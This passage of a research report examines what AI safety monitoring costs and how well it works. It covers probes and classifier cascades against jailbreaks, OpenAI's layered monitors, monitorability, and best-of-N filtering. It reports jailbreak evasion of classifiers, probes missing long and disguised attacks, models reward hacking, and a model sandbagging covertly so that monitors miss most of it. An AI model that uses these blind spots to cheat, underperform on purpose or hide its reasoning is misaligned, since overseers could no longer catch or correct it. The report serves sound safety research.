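| Cascade with a probe first | 3.5% | 0.8% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

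The final system uses about 43 times less compute than the exchange classifier. The cascade formula fits the totals for both cascades if running the newest classifier on all traffic would take about 64% as much compute as the older design. In that case, the newest classifier and its faster software reduce compute by a factor of 2.3 (the paper puts it at 3), and checking only 5.5% of traffic reduces it by a further factor of 18.

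The new methods contributed less to the fall in refusals. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 2025 figure of 0.38%, but their own rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073%. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two systems before it.

The evidence on robustness is weaker than it looks in the table. The final system has the lowest rate of vulnerabilities, but that rate is based on a single discovery. If its true rate were the same as the exchange classifier's, testers would still find at most one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts nearly half the time. Even at the older design's rate, this would happen about 12% of the time. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the older design's rate, which is better evidence that reading prompts and answers together helps. The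 results support the conclusion that Anthropic greatly reduced the compute needed for screening with no visible loss of protection.

Nobody in the bounty program found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours. But expert attackers working outside the program found universal jailbreaks for the cascade of two classifiers, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

### Where probes fail

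A probe may fail on inputs that don't resemble its training examples. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied this by training probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes on short prompts and tested them on very long ones. In the harmful long prompts, the request came before, after or among large amounts of ordinary code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

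The simplest probe, which averages its scores over the whole prompt, missed 99% of the long attacks because a few harmful tokens barely change the average. If 100 harmful tokens each score 10 points higher than the other 900,000, they raise the average by about 0.001. Using the highest score instead avoids this problem, but in a long prompt, any of hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens could score high by chance and cause a false alarm.

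Kramár and colleagues selected a compromise probe that takes a weighted average over every run of 10 consecutive tokens, having learned which tokens to weight more heavily, and keeps the highest average. The table compares it with some alternatives. An attention probe also learns which tokens to weight but averages over the entire prompt. The disguised attacks are harmful requests that another model rewrote as stories. The last column combines errors on nine test sets and gives by far the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic.

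| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, plain average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, running average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 14.2% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 43.4% | 3.53% |
| Selected probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
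| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 35.5% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as the detector | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 20.7% | 2.04% |

The running average in the second row is close to what Anthropic uses. It caught most attacks but flagged 14% of long harmless prompts and 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. Anthropic's probe was trained differently, so these numbers may not apply to it. But Anthropic compared its probe with separate classifiers only on exchanges of at most 20,000 tokens, so the results don't show how accurate the probe is on very long ones.

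Training on long prompts also solves the length problem, but it made training 22 times as expensive because the activations no longer fit in the chips' memory. This may be acceptable for one probe, but it becomes a burden when researchers want to try many designs. Kramár and colleagues trained each of their designs 100 times from different random starting points.

Better probe design helped less with the other failures. The selected probe missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns and 42% of disguised ones, about twice the rates for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The best probe design had a slightly higher weighted error than Flash, although Kramár and colleagues say at one point that it outperforms all the language models they tested. They also acknowledge that their methods do little against attackers who keep adapting.

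False alarms are another reason to have a language model check the prompts that the probe flags. The selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts. If one prompt in 100,000 were an attack, the probe would raise about 700 false alarms for each attack.

Unlike Anthropic's cascade, Google DeepMind's sends a prompt to a language model only when the probe's score is neither very low nor very high. Otherwise it accepts the probe's result. Sending 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than using Flash alone, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. A cascade could beat Flash at about one fiftieth of its cost, which by the formula means sending it only 2% of prompts. Google has since put misuse probes into the public versions of Gemini.

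### Detecting cheating by the model itself

Developers can use the same technique to look for misconduct by an AI agent instead of its user. One example is reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score on a task by a shortcut its developers didn't want, such as finding the answer key. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) examined three of the most capable open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three tests of agents' abilities and found reward hacking in 50–96% of attempts, depending on the model and the test. Goodfire counts fairly mild behavior, including reasoning about hidden tests and copying a remembered solution after being told to solve the problem independently, so these rates don't measure how often the models did something serious, such as breaking into a system.

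To build its detector, Goodfire first found a direction in the model's activations that separates cheating from honest work. It did this by taking the difference between the average activations on simple, artificial examples of cheating code and honest code. It then checked which passages of internet text lay furthest along this direction. One was about manufacturers designing computers to do well on speed tests rather than in ordinary use, and another was about an AI system that hid information in an image to cheat. Since neither passage resembles the original code, the direction probably represents something like the general idea of gaming a measure.

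Goodfire reports that probes for this signal worked well beyond their training data and caught cases that language models missed when they read the agents' chains of thought. This matters because an agent can leave its cheating out of what it writes. Goodfire suggests using the probes to pause training runs and to find faulty tasks that reward cheating. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in the result, but other developers also use probes this way. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists probes as the first layer of the company's monitoring system.

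A probe saves less when it reads a model that wouldn't otherwise be running. Goodfire built probes for Rakuten that detect personal data by reading a separate "sidecar" model. Goodfire says this costs 10 to 500 times less than asking a language model to judge the text. That is well short of the savings above, partly because the cost includes running the sidecar. This approach is still useful to a company that buys access to a model and can't see its activations.

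### Does a probe improve with the model?

A developer can't simply move a probe to a new model. The probe's weights apply to one model's activations, and another model may have a different number of activations, with different information in the same positions. Each new model needs a new probe, so probes don't, strictly speaking, get better automatically.

Retraining takes little compute, however. Most of that compute goes to running the new model on the labeled examples to collect activations. Training Llama 3.1 405B used as much compute as running the model on 47 trillion tokens, so running it on a billion tokens of examples would take about 0.002% of its training compute. The developer can reuse the examples, and models can label them. Testing the result is harder to automate. People spent 1,700 hours attacking Anthropic's final system, which is most of a working year for one person, and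 a new model or a new kind of attack may require repeating that work.

It may be possible to detect harmful text without training a classifier on labeled examples. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, instead used individual neurons, the small units inside a network, as detectors. The neurons did better than keyword search but usually worse than trained classifiers. A person or an AI agent still has to choose suitable neurons in each new model.

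A retrained probe plausibly works better on a more capable model, because a model that understands disguised requests better should have activations that distinguish them more clearly. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that a linear probe did about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the guarded model. If that ratio held at every size, a probe on a model ten times larger would match a classifier ten times larger, while adding almost no compute. But the main experiments on Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each test a single guarded model, so they can't show whether the ratio holds.

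The same work also tested a detector that falls between a probe and a separate classifier. It retrained a copy of only the model's final layer, and this detector beat a classifier a quarter of the model's size. In a model with 50 layers that each use the same compute, running one extra layer adds about 2% to inference compute, compared with 25% for the separate classifier. Widening the model reduces a linear probe's relative overhead but not the extra layer's, which falls only as the model gets deeper.

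## Monitoring with models that read another model's reasoning

A probe's score can flag suspicious activity inside a model, but it doesn't show what the model was doing or why. Developers therefore also use reasoning monitors, language models that read the record of another model's work and reason about it before judging it. These monitors are especially useful for agents, because an agent may take hundreds of steps that each look harmless but together amount to a break-in.

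The record of an agent's run contains its instructions, its chain of thought, its tool calls (such as the commands it ran) with their results, and its final output. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, compares monitors that read different parts of this record. A chain-of-thought monitor reads the instructions and the reasoning. An action monitor reads the instructions, tool calls and outputs. A full-context monitor, the kind OpenAI uses on real traffic, reads everything.

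The monitor returns a type of misbehavior, such as deception or data theft, and a severity from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. Level 4 covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan.

Reading a model's reasoning helps most when its actions are ambiguous. OpenAI's tests indicate that a monitor that sees only the actions can usually flag highly destructive ones. But when a model does badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, its actions look the same as honest mistakes.

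### What sets the cost

By the rule of two operations per parameter per token, a reasoning monitor's overhead is roughly

overhead = c × (M/N) × (1 + r)

Here c is the share of the agent's tokens that the monitor reads, M and N are the numbers of parameters in the monitor and the agent, and r is the number of tokens the monitor writes for each token it reads. If the monitor is as large as the agent, reads all of its tokens, and writes one token for every ten it reads, the overhead is 110%. If the monitor is one tenth the size of the agent, still reads everything, and writes as much as it reads, the overhead is 20%.

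The actual chip time can be higher for two reasons. A model has to write tokens one at a time but can read many at once, so writing a token takes more chip time than reading one. The monitor may also read the same text repeatedly. If it checks a long run at ten evenly spaced points and starts from the beginning each time, it reads 5.5 times as much text as it would in a single pass. Storing the results of its earlier reading avoids most of this extra work.

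Developers have a reason to use their newest model as the monitor, though researchers disagree about whether a much smaller one would be good enough. When the newest model is the monitor, M/N stays near 1 however large the models become, so the overhead doesn't shrink with scale as a probe's does. Developers can reduce it only by having the monitor read or generate fewer tokens.

### From one monitor to several layers

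In March 2026, OpenAI described a system that monitored the coding agents used by its own staff. GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of the company's most powerful models at the time, read the full context of 99.9% of internal coding traffic. IT Brief UK reported that the system had covered tens of millions of runs in five months. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate-severity alerts, many of them while OpenAI was deliberately attacking the system, and no real conversation reached the highest severity level. That is at most about one alert per 10,000 runs, which is few enough for people to review.

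With this design, a scheming model might not report a copy of itself. OpenAI's researchers took this risk seriously but still thought their strongest models were the best monitors. They also had older models read the runs. Most of the misbehavior they found came from models trying too hard to finish the task. A model with that fault has no clear reason to protect a copy of itself, though a model with its own long-term goals might have one.

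The clean record at the highest level applied only to coding traffic. Before the Hugging Face break-in that summer, OpenAI mainly monitored internal deployments and its largest reinforcement learning runs, not all training and inference with tools. In August, it began to require monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. For Astra, it required monitoring whenever the model used tools.

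The new system is a cascade. OpenAI numbers its automated layers from 0 to 3:

- Layer 0 consists of activation probes, which run on every token the model writes.
- Layer 1 is a model that reviews the activity.
- Layer 2 is an agent that investigates.
- Layer 3 is a further automated investigation.

The later stages check tool actions, any available reasoning and the whole sequence of events for signs of unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behavior or attempts to defeat safeguards.

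The last stage of monitoring is human review. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. If the system finds that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to show that the alert is false, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. At those limits, a model could keep working for an hour after the system first flagged a problem. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra took up to 12 hours to find and exploit unknown flaws in a hardened operating system. A pause after an hour would have been soon enough to interrupt that attack, but it would be too late to stop a model from deleting files.

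OpenAI extended similar monitoring to customers when it released Astra on September 3. The monitoring covers the model's use of tools in ChatGPT, the coding product Codex and the Responses API, one of the interfaces that let other companies' software call the model. This system can pause or end a conversation without waiting for a person, and some users can read an explanation and decide whether to resume. But the monitor runs alongside the agent instead of approving each action beforehand, so harm can occur before it intervenes. The monitor also reads some API requests that contain nothing linking them to earlier ones, so it can't assemble them into a full run or pause that run.

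### What the 20% covers

OpenAI's estimate of roughly 20% dates from August, before it extended the monitoring to customers. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* cites a spokesperson who said the figure reflects internal research. The article says the system covers all inference with Astra, but OpenAI says it covers only inference with tools.

The 20% is also a share of inference compute only. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, at 2N operations per token, and then trains on them, at 6N. If the run trains once on every token it generates, the total is 8N per token. Monitoring adds 20% of 2N, or 0.4N, which is 5% of the run's operations. Monitoring's share of chip time is probably higher, because generating tokens uses chips less efficiently than training does.

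For customers' use, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) mentions only a "significant compute cost". This recurring expense could turn out to be the larger one.

OpenAI's figure is about 25 times the overhead of Anthropic's final cascade, but the two systems do different jobs. Anthropic's second stage judges one exchange, while OpenAI's later stages reconstruct what an agent did over a long run and reason about it. If OpenAI had skipped the low-compute layers and used a monitor as large as the agent, with the monitor writing one token for every ten it read, a 20% overhead would have been enough to read only about 18% of the traffic.

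### Longer reasoning is easier to monitor

OpenAI's main tests of monitorability come from *Monitoring Monitorability*, a December 2025 paper by Guan and colleagues. In each test, a model performs a task and a monitor answers a question about what the model did. In some tests, the task includes a planted hint, and the monitor judges whether the hint influenced the model's answer. In others, the monitor identifies which steps the model took on a problem with few possible solutions, or whether the model cheated on a coding task.

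The score is the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 0.

Guan and colleagues found that monitors generally score higher when the monitored model writes a longer chain of thought, and that monitors with access to the reasoning do much better than those that read only actions. When a weaker model monitored a stronger one, letting the monitor think longer improved detection, and did so faster if the monitor could read the stronger model's reasoning. Raising r in the cost formula therefore improves detection more when the chain of thought is informative.

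A developer can also make the monitored model write out more reasoning. Suppose a large model solves a task after brief reasoning, and a model a quarter of its size matches it by writing six times as many tokens. The smaller model uses 6/4 = 1.5 times the compute, so the monitorability tax is 50%.

That figure leaves out the monitor, which now has six times as much to read. If the monitor is a tenth of the large model's size, its compute rises from 0.1 to 0.6 times what the large model used. The total, including the monitor, rises from 1.1 to 2.1, an increase of 91%. A smaller monitor might be enough for the smaller model, which would make the increase smaller. The developer also needs a smaller model that can match the large one's capability by thinking longer, and such a model may not exist for the hardest tasks.

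### Newer models write less of their reasoning down

In the same tests, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor, OpenAI found that Astra's chain of thought was less informative than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most lengths. Most of the overall gap arose because Astra writes shorter chains of thought and more often writes almost none. The gap narrowed when the two models' chains were equally long, but it remained in two sets of tests, one on destructive actions and one on health questions that mention the patient's opinion. In those cases, the planted hint changed Astra's answers, while its chain of thought contained a plausible justification that seemed independent of the hint.

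Action monitors scored higher on Astra than on its predecessor. Part of the increase is real progress, since Astra's final answers more often disclosed that it had relied on the hint. In one test, though, the score rose only because Astra hid its violation less well. Full-context monitors, which OpenAI relies on, scored lower on Astra at most of the lengths tested.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measured what Astra can do without written reasoning. The measure was a time horizon, which is how long humans take on competition math problems that a model solves half the time. The institute also tested whether models follow instructions about their chain of thought, such as avoiding certain words. A model that can control its reasoning on request might also be able to control it for its own purposes.

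| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Math time horizon without written reasoning (UK institute) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Instructions about the chain of thought obeyed (UK institute) | 48% | 93% |
| The same, for chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |

The institute cautions that Astra's training data may have included some of the math problems, which would inflate its time horizon. The institute also had trouble reading Astra's reasoning through the interface that customers use, which shows only summaries. Up to 80% of these summaries were missing on long simulated cyberattacks. An outside company running its own monitor would therefore sometimes have little to read besides Astra's actions.

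In Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026), the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt calls it "extremely concerning" that Astra seems to solve hard competition problems without writing out its reasoning. Press reports had suggested that OpenAI deliberately limited the visible reasoning to improve the model's abilities. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the reporting confused and said he wanted to prevent it from starting a race toward models that nobody can monitor. The essay *Astra is hard to monitor* predicts that within a year, monitoring models by reading their reasoning will very probably be unable to do what developers now rely on it to do.

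Later evidence suggests that Astra is part of a trend. In November 2026, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that models' ability to reason without writing out their steps closely tracks improvements in pretraining. If that continues, better pretraining alone will make models harder to monitor, because each improved base model will need to write down less of its reasoning. In December, the UK institute reported that frontier models in general are becoming harder to oversee and that no other method can yet fully replace visible reasoning.

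Reinforcement learning may contribute too. Guan and colleagues found that it did not materially reduce monitorability at the scale used in 2025. But Astra's control over its chain of thought rose markedly during reinforcement learning, an increase OpenAI had not seen in earlier models. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not cause this by directly rewarding or penalizing the chain of thought, and is still looking for the cause.

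### A cheaper monitor can miss more

Shorter reasoning reduces the compute needed for monitoring. If a model's chain of thought shrinks from 1,000 tokens to 100, the monitor has a tenth as much reasoning to read. Monitoring compute as a percentage of the model's own compute hardly changes, because both have fallen. A company that tracked only these two measures would see an improvement or no change, even if the missing 900 tokens had contained the evidence the monitor needed.

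Comparisons of monitoring cost need to hold the detection rate fixed. Suppose cheaper chips halve the cost of a monitor, but the monitored model reveals less in its reasoning, so the detection rate falls from 80% to 40%. The cost per detected incident is unchanged, but the monitor now misses 60% of incidents instead of 20%.

OpenAI's sandbagging tests show that reading everything doesn't guarantee detection. The company told Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to do worse on purpose on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and both lowered their accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9%. The first layer of its production monitoring caught almost none of this, even when the instructions didn't mention monitoring. When OpenAI told the models to hide the sandbagging, a monitor built to look for it in the chain of thought still caught nearly all of it in GPT-5.6 Sol, but less than 11% in Astra. OpenAI concludes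 that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly.

Reasoning monitors still work well when the model has to write out its reasoning. OpenAI asked Astra to secretly solve math problems that take it between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens while doing a programming task. A full-context monitor looking for irrelevant math detected it every time. This is good evidence that Astra can't conceal long reasoning inside innocent text. But monitoring protects only against misbehavior on tasks that need written reasoning, and the rise in the time horizon from 4 to 31 minutes suggests that fewer tasks do.

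Lower monitorability also makes it harder to tell whether a model is safer. OpenAI uses monitoring, along with fixed tests and adversarial audits, to measure alignment (*How we measure alignment*, 2026). When it had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol redo the last step of 54,218 internal coding tasks, its monitor flagged Astra for severe misbehavior 34 times and Sol 73 times. OpenAI presents this as evidence that Astra is better aligned, but the monitor judged misbehavior from the chain of thought, so a model that behaved just as badly as Sol and revealed half as much of it would have produced nearly the same numbers.

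Other evidence suggests that much of the improvement is real. OpenAI planted a tempting but forbidden target in very difficult hacking problems. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on it in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. This result doesn't depend on reading Astra's reasoning, though it covers only one kind of temptation. OpenAI decided to release Astra based on such results, and regards the model's alignment as the main protection and monitoring as an additional one.

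### Training models to be monitorable

Developers may be able to train models to produce a more informative chain of thought. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) point out in *Monitorability Is Trainable* that ordinary training rewards a model for good outputs, so its reasoning has to help produce them but doesn't have to be informative about them. They add a training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the output.

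For each prompt x, the model writes n chains of thought z₁ to zₙ, each followed by an output o. The reward for pair i is

r_i = (1/|o_i|) × [log π(o_i | x, z_i) − log of the average over k of π(o_i | x, z_k)]

Here π is the probability the model gives to the output, and |o_i| is the output's length in tokens. The reward measures how much more likely the output is after its own chain of thought than after a typical one for the same prompt. For example, with two chains of thought and a one-token output, if the output has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and 0.2 after the other, the average is 0.5 and the reward is log(0.8/0.5), or 0.47. If the probability is 0.5 after both, the chain carries no information about the output and the reward is 0.

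Two additions make the method more robust. Training concentrates on the least informative 75% of the chains of thought, so that the model can't score well by improving the ones that are already clear. A penalty for changing which outputs follow a given chain also discourages the model from developing a private code. The method never uses a monitor's verdicts, so it doesn't reward the model for fooling a particular monitor.

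Anwar and colleagues first tested the method on gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model that they had trained to reason more briefly. Another model rated the chains of thought from 0 to 4 for completeness and clarity. On the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, brief reasoning had lowered the average rating from 3.79 to 3.48. The new training recovered 56% of that loss and kept 80% of the reduction in tokens. It carried over less well to other subjects, recovering 42% of the loss on a broad knowledge test and 24% on competition math. The initial loss was small, so this test is only modest evidence that the method could fix reasoning that has become uninformative.

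The second, harder test used a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and leave the cheating out of its reasoning.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions that cheat | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Cheating that the monitor catches | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Honest solutions wrongly flagged | 2.9% | 3.9% |
| Solutions that really work | 11.2% | 48.6% |

Undetected cheating fell from about 85% of solutions to about 17%, mostly because the model cheated less and to a lesser extent because detection improved. The monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining cheating. Without the penalty on changed outputs, the monitor caught 54.5% of the cheating but wrongly flagged 20.1% of honest solutions.

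Anwar and colleagues also report that both chain-of-thought monitors and activation probes became better at predicting unsafe behavior in models whose reasoning had not been degraded.

The extra training compute is needed only once. This type of reinforcement learning already samples several answers per prompt, so the main addition is scoring each output after every chain of thought instead of only its own. Longer reasoning, however, takes the developer more compute every time someone uses the model. In the first test, giving up 20% of the saved tokens was in effect a small monitorability tax of this kind.

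One weakness of the reward is that a chain of thought can predict an output without explaining it. A chain that reads only "the answer is B" predicts the output B almost perfectly but doesn't show that the model knew the right answer was C. The higher completeness ratings suggest that the training did more than produce such chains. Still, a monitor most needs the model's reasons when the model is sandbagging, and the largest model in these two tests is far less capable than Astra.

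## Drawing many answers and filtering them

When a monitor flags an answer, the developer can refuse the request or let the model try again. A language model picks each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce both a safe answer and an unsafe one. Two methods use this randomness, and neither requires further training.

Best-of-N keeps whichever of N answers a reward model scores highest. In rejection sampling, the model writes one answer and a filter accepts or rejects it. After a rejection the model draws again, until the filter accepts an answer or the system reaches a limit. (Some papers use "rejection sampling" for best-of-N as well. N now means the number of draws, not the number of parameters.)

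Generation compute grows in proportion to the number of draws, so Leike could use best-of-N as a yardstick for the alignment tax. Best-of-16 adds 1,500% to generation compute, before counting the scorer, whatever the model's size. The draws can run in parallel, so the user doesn't wait much longer, but this takes more chips. Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, put practical values of N at 4 to 128, and note that matching the best training methods may take an N between 1,000 and 60,000.

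### What a filter lets through

Suppose that 10% of a model's answers are unsafe, and that its filter accepts 5% of the unsafe answers and rejects 10% of the good ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 100 are unsafe and 900 are good. The filter accepts 5 of the unsafe answers and 810 of the good ones, so about 0.6% of the accepted answers (5 of 815) are unsafe. The model needs an average of 1,000/815, or about 1.23, draws to get one accepted answer. If the filter is a tenth of the model's size and checks every draw, the total compute overhead is about 35%.

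Allowing more draws doesn't reduce the 0.6%. The model draws again only after a rejection, and the new answer has the same chance of being unsafe and of fooling the filter as the one before. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives the general formula for the share of accepted answers that are good:

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p) × (F/T))

Here p is the share of the model's answers that are good, T is the share of good answers the filter accepts, and F is the share of bad answers it accepts. With p = 0.9, T = 0.9 and F = 0.05, 99.4% of accepted answers are good. The formula doesn't include the number of draws, so drawing more answers doesn't reduce the 0.6% that are bad. To reduce it, the developer has to improve the filter or the model. Halving either F or the model's share of bad answers lowers it to about 0.3%.

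If the system refused whenever the filter rejected the first answer, 5 users in 1,000 (0.5%) would receive an unsafe answer, slightly fewer than with redrawing. But redrawing gives the 185 users whose first answer the filter rejected an answer instead of a refusal, which reduces the filter's performance tax.

Redrawing until the filter accepts an answer can also be much more dangerous than the example suggests, because the 0.6% figure is calculated as if every prompt were equally risky. Suppose one prompt in nine leads to unsafe answers 90% of the time and the rest never do. The model's overall rate is still 10%. But on a risky prompt, each draw has a 4.5% chance of giving an unsafe answer that the filter accepts and only a 9% chance of giving a good one that it accepts, so a third of the accepted answers are unsafe. Over all prompts, 3.7% of users get an unsafe answer, compared with 0.5%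 if the system refuses after the first rejection. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) similarly divides tasks into easy and hard ones in its model of an imperfect verifier.

A low limit on redraws reduces this problem, but the developer has to decide what happens when the system reaches the limit. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) describes a system that filters an answer as the model writes it, using a probe to predict whether the finished answer will be safe. If every candidate for the next step fails, the system continues with the one that scored highest, so it may still produce something unsafe. *SafeSpec* (2026) describes a system that goes back to an earlier point in the answer when a safety score falls too low. It inserts a prompt to reflect on safety, to make safe continuations more likely, and then draws several.

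Real filters may also miss more than 5% of harmful responses. In *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026), a safety judge confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful responses, or 11.2%. Two widely used safety classifiers, Llama-Guard-3 and WildGuard, missed 10.9% and 12.4% under comparable conditions. In the example above, a miss rate of 11.2% would raise the floor to 1.4%. Requiring higher confidence from the judge cut its miss rate to 1.9%, but raised the share of all responses left to another check from 19.4% to 63%.

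Running the same filter several times on each answer and taking a majority vote may not help, because this removes the filter's random errors but makes its consistent ones worse. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* gives an example in which 60% of wrong answers pass the verifier three times out of four, while the other 40% rarely pass. A single check accepts 47% of wrong answers. A majority vote over many checks accepts 60%, because the answers that usually pass a single check always pass the vote. If 40% of the model's answers are correct and the verifier accepts 90% of those, the share of accepted answers that are correct falls from 56% to 50%.

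### How far best-of-N changes a model

With best-of-N there is no fixed standard for acceptance, so more draws do change the result. Researchers measure the change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of how much more likely the new system is than the original model to give the answers it gives. For best-of-N, it is at most

log N − (N − 1)/N

The formula comes from ranking each answer by u, the fraction of the model's answers that score lower. For a single draw, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of N draws, its probability density is N × u^(N−1), and averaging the logarithm of that density gives the formula. The divergence is 3.6 for 100 draws and 8.2 for 10,000. The formula is only an upper bound, as *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) discusses, because a model may give the same answer more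 than once. For example, if a model always gives the same answer, filtering doesn't change its output and the divergence is zero for any N.

The density never exceeds N, so best-of-N can't make any answer more than N times as likely as it was originally. If one answer in a million is harmful but gets a high score from the reward model, best-of-100 returns such an answer on at most one in 10,000 prompts on average. Reinforcement learning against the same reward model has no such limit.

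### When more draws make answers worse

The reward model is only an approximation of what people want. The more answers it chooses from, the more likely it is to pick one that it overrates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's preferences, used these smaller models to choose among answers, and then scored the chosen answers with the gold model.

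True quality rose at first and later fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in quality followed

R = d × (α − β × d)

The α term describes how quickly selection improves quality at first, and the β term describes how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that gain. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose this curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, and it then correctly predicted the results of an experiment with up to 60,000.

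The curve is quite flat near its peak. The table shows what this means for, as an example, a reward model whose best N is 100.

| Draws | KL divergence | Share of the largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 66% |
| 10 | 1.40 | 86% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 92% |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 56% |

Ten draws achieve most of the gain with a tenth of the compute. For a reward model like this one, a company that pays for every draw would probably stop well before overoptimization became a problem. However, the curve shows average quality, which can keep rising while a few answers become dangerous.

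Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare the decline in true quality to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. They prove that, under fairly general assumptions, true quality either moves in one direction as N grows or changes direction exactly once. Because it can't fall, recover and fall again, the best N is much easier to find.

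Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, look at problems with definite right and wrong answers. With few draws, what matters is whether right answers score higher on average. With many draws, only the highest scores matter, and those come from whichever group's scores are more spread out. If both groups' scores follow bell curves and wrong answers have the wider spread, the best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at about

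N* = exp[(difference in average score)² / (2 × (difference in spread)²)]

If right answers score 1 point higher on average than wrong ones, N* is about 260 when the standard deviation of wrong answers' scores is 0.3 points larger than that of right answers' scores, and 7 when it is 0.5 points larger.

This seems to be common. Yano and colleagues tested six reward models, all from near the top of a recent ranking, on mathematics and programming problems, with 10,000 answers for each combination of problem and model. Right answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. A reward model can therefore do well on a test that compares pairs of answers and still choose badly among thousands.

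### Hedging against the reward model's errors

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, derive a bound on how far best-of-N falls short of the best achievable quality. Leaving out constants and a logarithm, and measuring quality from 0 to 1, it is

shortfall ≤ C/N + ε × √N

C is small when the model often produces good answers, and ε is the reward model's typical error. With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the bound is about 1.03 for 10 draws, 0.2 for 100 and 1.0 for 10,000. More draws make it more likely that the set includes a good answer, but also that it includes one the reward model overrates. Huang and colleagues prove that the second problem is real by constructing cases in which the shortfall does grow this way.

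Their remedy is to give high scores less influence. The algorithm draws a batch of answers, calculates a cutoff from their scores, and accepts each answer with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the cutoff. It is more likely to choose an answer with an extreme score, but doesn't do so automatically. The method's guarantee doesn't get worse as N grows.

The table shows how much, in percent, each method improved the accuracy of Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, with up to 8,192 draws. GSM8K contains school mathematics, MATH contains harder problems, and the MMLU questions cover mathematics and chemistry.

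| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-N | GSM8K, hedged | MMLU, best-of-N | MMLU, hedged | MATH, best-of-N | MATH, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4B | −5.6 | 0.9 | −5.6 | −0.7 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Gemma-RM, 2B | 4.1 | 5.6 | 7.6 | 14.3 | 15.4 | 18.4 |
| Llama-RM, 3B | 12.1 | 12.0 | 25.4 | 24.5 | 41.7 | 41.5 |
| Armo-RM, 7B | 13.1 | 12.4 | 16.2 | 21.1 | 21.7 | 26.7 |

With the weakest reward model, the model did worse on GSM8K with 8,192 draws than with a single draw, and hedging prevented this loss. With Llama-RM, there was almost no loss. Many of the differences between the methods are within the margin of error, and Huang and colleagues used the best setting of their own method for each comparison. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) finds that plain best-of-N can perform optimally when answers are judged by how often they beat a competitor's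 instead of by their average quality.

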